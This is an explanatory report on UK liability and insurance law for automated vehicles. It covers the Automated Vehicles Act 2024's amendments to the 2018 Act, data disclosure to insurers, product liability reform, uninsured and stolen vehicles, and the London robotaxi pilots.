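In 2026, Jess Scaife of the insurer Intact said that motor insurers were not yet ready for the complex liability and recovery problems that automated vehicles would create (Hughes, 2026, *Intact's Scaife unpicks software liability in motor claims*).

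### Product liability reform since 2025

The general review began almost four years after the joint report recommended it. The Law Commission of England and Wales, working without its Scottish counterpart, published the terms of reference on 8 December 2025. The *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose" and list insurers among those who had expressed concerns. The Law Commission's consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, after which Parliament would have to legislate.

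The provisional proposals summarised on the Law Commission's *Product liability* page would remove most of the doubt about software. The definition of "product" would include software and AI systems, and providing a product by download would count as supplying it. An insurer could therefore bring a claim over a faulty update sent over the air.

The Law Commission also proposes that, where proving a defect is exceptionally difficult, the court should presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Section 5 lets the insurer rely on whatever liability the manufacturer has to the victim, so this presumption ought to help insurers too. But a manufacturer might argue that a large insurer with its own experts does not face exceptional difficulty, even if an injured cyclist would.

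The proposals would do less about the other two problems. The Law Commission would keep the existing defences but adapt them for digital products, so manufacturers could probably still rely on the development risks defence. It would extend the 10-year limit to 25 years only for latent harm, which takes time to appear, so the extension would rarely apply to collision injuries, which are usually obvious at once. For most motor claims, the more useful proposal is to restart the 10-year period when the producer substantially modifies the product. Parties could often argue over whether a routine software update counts as a substantial modification.

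The EU has already changed its law with Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 directive. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains that the new definition of "product" includes software, software updates and AI. Member states must implement the directive by December 2026, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date. It also eases the claimant's burden of proof through rebuttable presumptions and, according to Freshfields' *What's next for UK product liability?* (2025), extends the 10-year limit to 25 years in some cases.

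The Directive does not change the 1987 Act, which remains the law in Great Britain. A company that sent the same faulty update to cars in Germany and Britain would have to accept in Germany that the update was a product, but could dispute this in Britain.

The law may treat hacking separately. An insurer that pays for a crash caused by hacking may have trouble recovering its money from the company whose poor security made the attack possible. In October 2026, the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the Law Commission's review. It was unclear whether ministers meant civil liability or new legal duties on suppliers (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*).

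### The records an insurer needs

Insurers currently rely heavily on what their customers tell them about an accident, but with automated vehicles this will often be impossible. The person in the driving seat may not have been looking at the road, or may be the one claiming compensation, and some vehicles will travel empty. Even a person who saw the accident will have less reason to help, because their driving and no-claims bonus are unlikely to be at issue. The Forum of Insurance Lawyers told the Law Commissions that without vehicle data, claims "would be very difficult if not impossible to defend".

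Recommendation 73 set out the minimum. The vehicle should record the date, time and location whenever:

- someone activates or deactivates a self-driving feature
- the vehicle asks the person in the driving seat to take over
- the vehicle detects a collision.

International rules for automated lane-keeping systems already required the vehicle to record these events with the date and time, and the Law Commissions added the location. Collision sensors may miss a gentle impact with a pedestrian or cyclist. If somebody alleges a collision that the vehicle did not detect, the insurer can at least use these records to check whether the vehicle was in the area and driving itself.

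The lane-keeping rules require a vehicle to have storage for only about six months of records, after which it can overwrite them. The Law Commissions first considered requiring victims to notify the police or the insurer within a set period, such as six months. Lawyers and claimants' groups objected that people with good reasons for delay would lose their rights. The Law Commissions then proposed keeping the data for three years, the standard time limit for bringing a claim. Half of the respondents agreed, and the rest were divided over whether three years was too long or too short.

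The final figure was 39 months. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers and others had pointed out that claims often arrive on or just before the last day of the three years. If the company deleted the data that day, the insurer would have no chance to ask for it. Three extra months would give the insurer time to request the data and the company time to find it. If the insurer asked within the 39 months, the company would have to keep the data until it had handed it over.

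The Law Commissions did not think this would be a heavy burden. The required records form a simple text file with about 5,000 entries a year, which the company could upload to a central server.

Some claims will still arrive after the records have been deleted. An eight-year-old injured in England has until the age of 21 to sue, but the company may have deleted the records almost 10 years before then. The insurer's claim against the manufacturer under the 1987 Act would also have expired, because that Act sets a 10-year limit. Respondents who wanted a longer storage period suggested up to 21 years, but the Law Commissions chose to cover the great majority of claims rather than all of them.

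The basic records are also much more useful for paying victims than for recovering money from manufacturers. They can show that the car was driving itself when it hit the cyclist, but not why it failed to brake. To prove a defect, the insurer would probably need sensor recordings and details of the software, and the company it wants to sue may hold them.

### Who may see the data

The Law Commissions proposed a legal duty to disclose data to insurers, partly to simplify data protection. A company needs a lawful basis to share personal data. Without a specific duty, it would have to weigh the insurer's and victim's interests against the privacy of the person in the car. The Law Commissions were also concerned that companies might refuse to release data to independent insurers, forcing customers to buy insurance from a preferred partner.

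Of the 80 people and organisations that answered, 63 (79%) supported the duty to share data with insurers, five (6%) opposed it and 12 (15%) gave other responses. Insurers wanted deadlines and penalties because they feared that manufacturers would otherwise favour their own insurance partners. Manufacturers feared that insurers would ask for more data than they needed to settle with victims, and would search it for evidence to use in product liability claims.

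Manufacturers have a reasonable interest in preventing unlimited searches through their technical data. But section 5 gives insurers a right to claim against them, and that right is of little use if the manufacturer can withhold the evidence of a defect.

In Recommendation 74, the Law Commissions called for a duty to disclose data "where the data is necessary to decide claims fairly and accurately". They did not specify whether "claims" included an insurer's secondary claim against the manufacturer. They hoped that the two industries would agree on the details, perhaps by using a neutral server. If not, Recommendation 75 would let the safety regulator issue a code of practice, which anyone disclosing the data would have to take into account.

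Section 14 of the 2024 Act lets the government make regulations about how the authorised self-driving entity, the company that answers to the regulator for how a vehicle drives, collects and shares information. The section does not itself contain the disclosure duty, but regulations can require the entity to share information with insurers. They must state the purpose of the sharing, and the wording of that purpose could settle the dispute over secondary claims. If the purpose is only to compensate victims, insurers may have to find another way to obtain evidence against manufacturers.

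The government began work on these rules in December 2025 with the Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. Ministers told the UK Parliament that insurers would need timestamps showing whether the system was active. According to Slaughter and May, the government was considering the 39-month storage period and wider access to data so that insurers could analyse accidents, model risks and set prices. It was also taking account of manufacturers' concerns about sharing too much data.

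Thatcham Research stressed the importance of access to data after a collision while the 2024 Act was being developed, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research supports automated vehicles consultation*. The government said it would consider mandatory data sharing "where necessary", but a commentator quoted in Traffic Technology Today found that phrase too vague. The commentator warned that without clear legal duties, separate agreements between companies could confuse consumers and slow the adoption of the technology. The call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reported later that year that the government had not yet published a formal response.

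Allchorne (2026), in *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?*, an article sponsored by his law firm, DAC Beachcroft, advised insurers to ask only for core data sets where possible. This may help them pay straightforward claims quickly and with less argument, but an insurer that wants its £150,000 back from the manufacturer will probably need more data.

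## What the review changed, and which vehicles the scheme now covers

The insurer-first scheme covers a self-driving vehicle only if it is an "automated vehicle", meaning that the Secretary of State for Transport has put it on a list published under the 2018 Act. Section 1 requires the Secretary of State to list vehicles that, in the minister's opinion, can safely drive themselves in at least some circumstances and may lawfully do so on roads in Great Britain. The list can identify vehicles by type, by the details in their registration documents or in some other way.

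The review recommended a fuller approval process, called authorisation, in which officials decide whether a vehicle's features can drive it safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. Keeping the 2018 Act's list as well would have meant two decisions about the same car. If ministers authorised a car but forgot to list it, the person in the driving seat could stop watching the road, but anyone the car injured would have no claim under section 2. Recommendation 70 therefore proposed that authorisation should replace listing, and that sections 2 to 6 and 8 of the Act should apply to every authorised vehicle.

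### Authorisation replaces the list

The UK Parliament adopted this recommendation in the 2024 Act. Under section 3, the Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle that passes the "self-driving test". To pass, it must have a feature designed to control it while nobody is monitoring the road in case they need to intervene immediately, and the feature must be able to do this safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The test depends on place and circumstances, so a car may pass it on motorways but not in towns.

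Each authorisation must specify where the feature passes the test, what engages and disengages it, and whether it needs a user-in-charge, meaning a person in the vehicle who could take the controls but is not driving while the feature is engaged. A public register lists the authorised self-driving entity for each authorisation. This should help insurers identify the company to approach after an accident, although being listed does not make the company liable to them.

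Paragraph 5 of Schedule 2 adapts the 2018 Act to this process. It removes section 1, adds the word "authorised" before "automated vehicle" throughout the liability provisions, and redefines when a vehicle is insured and when it is driving itself. Apart from the added word, the rules on causation and contributory negligence stay the same.

Adding "authorised" makes an injured person's claim depend on a single official decision that anyone can look up. It also excludes vehicles that drive themselves without approval, such as a car whose owner has installed homemade software. If such a car hits a cyclist, the owner was probably careless to trust it, so the cyclist should have an ordinary negligence claim.

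The Secretary of State may also suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation if, for example, the car no longer passes the self-driving test or the company behind it has ceased to exist. Under section 9, a suspended car stops counting as authorised only for a few listed purposes, which don't include insurers' liability under the 2018 Act. The insurer should therefore still have to pay if a driver uses the feature during a suspension and the car injures somebody. After a withdrawal, the car is presumably no longer authorised at all, so section 2 no longer applies. The 2024 Act requires safeguards to make people less likely to keep using such a car unknowingly, but it doesn't preserve the victim's claim if the safeguards fail.

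### "Driving itself" during a handover

The original definition of "driving itself" depended on whether anybody needed to monitor the vehicle. Under the new definition, an authorised vehicle is driving itself if it is travelling with one of its authorised features engaged. The authorisation determines when a feature counts as engaged.

The new definition should end the argument about Level 3 vehicles, because a car's SAE level will no longer matter once officials have authorised the feature. If someone engaged a motorway feature on a country lane, the insurer could argue under the original definition that the car needed monitoring there and so was not driving itself. Under the new definition, only whether the feature was engaged matters. A pedestrian could therefore claim from the insurer, although section 3(2) could still defeat a claim by the person who switched the system on.

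Handovers are a harder case. The 2024 Act calls a request to take over a "transition demand". The car must allow enough time for the user-in-charge to respond, keep driving safely in the meantime, and deal safely with the situation if the person does nothing. Suppose a car gives its user ten seconds to take over, but the user is asleep. When the time runs out, the car slows in its lane and clips a van. According to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, the user's immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives ends with the transition period. But if the feature remains engaged until the car stops, the car is still driving itself for the purposes of section 2. The user could therefore be prosecuted and still claim compensation from the insurer, with a reduction for ignoring the demand.

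If the authorisation instead treated the feature as disengaged after ten seconds, the user would then be an ordinary driver with no claim for their own injuries. So the officials who write the authorisation will decide who can claim as well as how the controls work.

The van's owner has less to worry about, because the same insurer pays whether the system was driving or a human driver was at fault, as the then transport minister Anthony Browne (2024) explained in a letter to the MP Bill Esterson. The owner could still go uncompensated if a human was driving and was not at fault.

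The new definition does not settle whether section 2 applies if a person grabs the wheel half a second before impact. If steering disengages the self-driving feature, the car was not driving itself when it crashed, even though it had created the danger while driving itself. Section 2 covers an accident "caused by" the vehicle "when driving itself", and a court could reasonably apply those words to the moment the danger arose, because otherwise a person could lose their claim by trying to prevent the crash.

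The new wording may be less likely to cover parked cars. Goudkamp already doubted that the original definition covered a car that had parked itself dangerously, and the new term, "travelling", is hard to apply to a parked car. A car waiting at traffic lights with the feature engaged is probably still travelling in the ordinary sense of being on a journey, but the Act does not make this explicit.

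Browne also wrote that someone injured by a vehicle with no user-in-charge would not need to show whether it was driving itself. That may often be true in practice, but section 2 makes no exception for these vehicles. The question could matter if a remote driver was controlling the vehicle. The Department for Transport has considered allowing remote driving for short periods or for parts of a route that the system cannot handle.

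### "Being used by an insured person" and the stolen car

The 2018 Act currently makes the insurer liable if "the vehicle is insured at the time of the accident". But British motor policies usually cover particular people's use of a vehicle. If someone borrows a friend's car and drives it under their own policy, there may be two policies, and the current wording doesn't make clear which insurer should pay. Schedule 2 replaces "insured" with "being used by an insured person" and defines the insurer as the one whose policy covers that person, so the claim should go to the borrower's insurer.

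This change disadvantages a pedestrian who is run over by a stolen car after the thief engages its self-driving feature. Under the original wording, the pedestrian can argue that the car was insured because the owner's policy was in force. Under the new wording, that argument fails because the thief was using the car and the policy does not cover the thief. The owner is not liable under section 2(2) either, because that provision applies only to vehicles exempt from compulsory insurance.

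The pedestrian would be better off if the thief had been driving. A court could then find the thief negligent, and the Road Traffic Act 1988 usually makes the vehicle's insurer pay such a judgment even though the policy does not cover thieves. If the car was driving itself, the pedestrian might have to argue that the thief was careless in switching the system on. Schedule 2 extends the criminal offence of taking a vehicle without authority to every authorised vehicle, including one that nobody can ride in, but makes no similar provision for compensating the victim.

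The new wording also leaves unclear who is "using" an empty car. For vehicles with no user-in-charge, Browne expected the licensed operator or the registered keeper to hold the insurance, and a court would probably treat one of them as the user on an ordinary journey. But if a hacker sends an empty car out of its owner's drive, the insurer could argue that the hacker was using it. That argument would undermine the government's 2017 assurance that insurers would have to pay for crashes caused by hacking.

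### Uninsured vehicles

The Law Commissions explained that the MIB's agreements on uninsured and untraced drivers both depend on a driver being liable to the victim. If an uninsured car was driving itself, there may be no such driver. There is also no section 2 claim for the MIB to meet, because that liability falls on an insurer and arises only if a policy exists.

Some people will not buy insurance. The Law Commissions pointed out that others may have an ordinary motor policy but fail to add cover for self-driving. According to the government's web page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), owners must insure such a vehicle "as self-driving". A policy without that cover would not meet the legal requirements, so a victim could have no claim under section 2 even if the owner had paid a premium every year.

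In their third consultation, the Law Commissions proposed that the government should arrange compensation for victims of uninsured automated vehicles. Every respondent who addressed the proposal supported it, and respondents thought it unfair to treat these victims worse than victims of other uninsured vehicles. In Recommendation 72, the Law Commissions called for compensation equivalent to that available under section 2(1). They wanted the problem resolved before the government authorised the first vehicle.

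The government has accepted the principle but has not announced a solution. It was already discussing the problem with the MIB when the Law Commissions published their third consultation paper in 2020. It accepted the review's recommendations in August 2022, and in December 2025 the Department for Transport said it was still "working with the MIB" to give victims a route to compensation. Schedule 2 does not provide one, and it may leave more victims without one because it removes the claim against a stolen car's insurer.

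Extending the existing MIB agreements to automated vehicles would not be enough if they still required a liable driver. The MIB would need to pay as though a valid policy had been in force. This change is small compared with the rest of the scheme, and the unanimous response suggests that the delay is not due to disagreement about whether victims should be compensated.

### What is in force in December 2026

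None of the amendments in paragraph 5 has taken effect. The official text of the 2024 Act, updated to 11 June 2026, shows that most of its liability and authorisation provisions are still waiting for a start date:

- **1 January 2026:** sections 55 and 56 took effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, they extend the offence of tampering with a vehicle to self-driving equipment and its software.
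- **15 May 2026:** most of Part 5 took effect, which allows the government to issue permits for automated passenger services.
- **7 January 2027:** regulations restricting how companies market automated vehicles will take effect, as Simmons & Simmons reported.
- **Late 2027:** the government expects to bring the remaining provisions into force, including authorisation and the changes to the 2018 Act.

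Until then, the 2018 Act applies in its original form, and the scheme covers only listed vehicles. The government's page showed no listed vehicles in May 2026. No vehicles can be authorised either, because section 3 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is not in force, and ministers cannot use it until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. More than five years after Part 1 of the 2018 Act came into force, there is no sign that it has ever applied to any vehicle.

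The first vehicle the scheme covers is likely to be in a driverless pilot. In its *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the Department for Transport told companies that a vehicle operating without a safety driver must be listed under section 1, and that its operator must show an insurance policy covering liability under section 2. The scheme will therefore cover these pilots before any vehicle is authorised, and before the Law Commissions' deadline for dealing with uninsured vehicles. The risk of uninsured vehicles is small while officials check each operator's policy, but it will grow once private owners have to arrange their own cover.

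Pilots may face another problem in 2027. When Schedule 2 takes effect, the list will end, and a listed vehicle without an authorisation would leave the scheme that day. Passenger permits can last up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert, so some could outlast the list. The 2024 Act allows ministers to make transitional rules, and to keep pilot vehicles in the scheme they will need to use that power or authorise the vehicles in time.

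### Who pays for accidents in London

On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in cars driven by software under supervision. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explained that Transport for London had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible throughout the journey. No operator in London had completed the first stage of the new permit process. A month later, the London Assembly Transport Committee reported in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe.

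Section 2 does not apply to the Uber and Wayve cars, because they are not listed and somebody must monitor them. If one hits a motorcyclist because the driver failed to brake in time, the motorcyclist can claim in negligence and the motor insurer pays. But if the software makes the car swerve too suddenly for a careful driver to correct, the driver is not at fault. Like the pedestrian in Goudkamp's example of a partly automated car, the motorcyclist may then have to sue Wayve or another company behind the technology.

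The insurer might pay anyway, as insurers often do when they cannot easily tell a defect from careless driving. The vehicle's recordings could make payment less likely by showing that the driver had no time to react. The driver would also have no claim on the compulsory policy for their own injuries.

The same rules apply to trials with a safety driver, which the government regulates through a separate code of practice. A passenger permit replaces taxi, private hire and bus licensing but does not create a claim against the insurer. If a vehicle operated under a permit without being listed, a victim would have to sue the manufacturer or prove that the safety driver or operator was negligent, in which case the negligent party's liability insurance should pay. Current guidance should prevent this for driverless services, because the Department for Transport treats listing as a condition of the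 permit.

For now, Londoners share the road with cars that software drives but have none of the protection Parliament created for accidents involving such software. Excluding these cars from the scheme is defensible while a human driver actually controls the risk. It becomes harder to defend as the software improves and drivers have less to do, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes.

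### The report to Parliament

Section 7 of the 2018 Act requires the Secretary of State to report to Parliament on how the scheme is working. Under the original section, the report is due within two years of the list's first publication. It must assess the list and how far Part 1 ensures appropriate insurance or other arrangements for vehicles that can safely drive themselves. Schedule 2 removes the assessment of the list, limits the other assessment to authorised vehicles, and starts the two years from the first authorisation.

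The duty covers uninsured vehicles well, since the insurance arrangements have clearly failed if a victim has no insurer to claim from. It does not expressly require ministers to examine causation or contributory negligence, the two subjects the Law Commissions wanted the government to revisit in light of experience.

Two years may also be too soon to provide much of that experience. The usual time limit for claims is three years, so a person injured on the first day could still have time to sue when the report reaches Parliament, and section 7 requires only one report.
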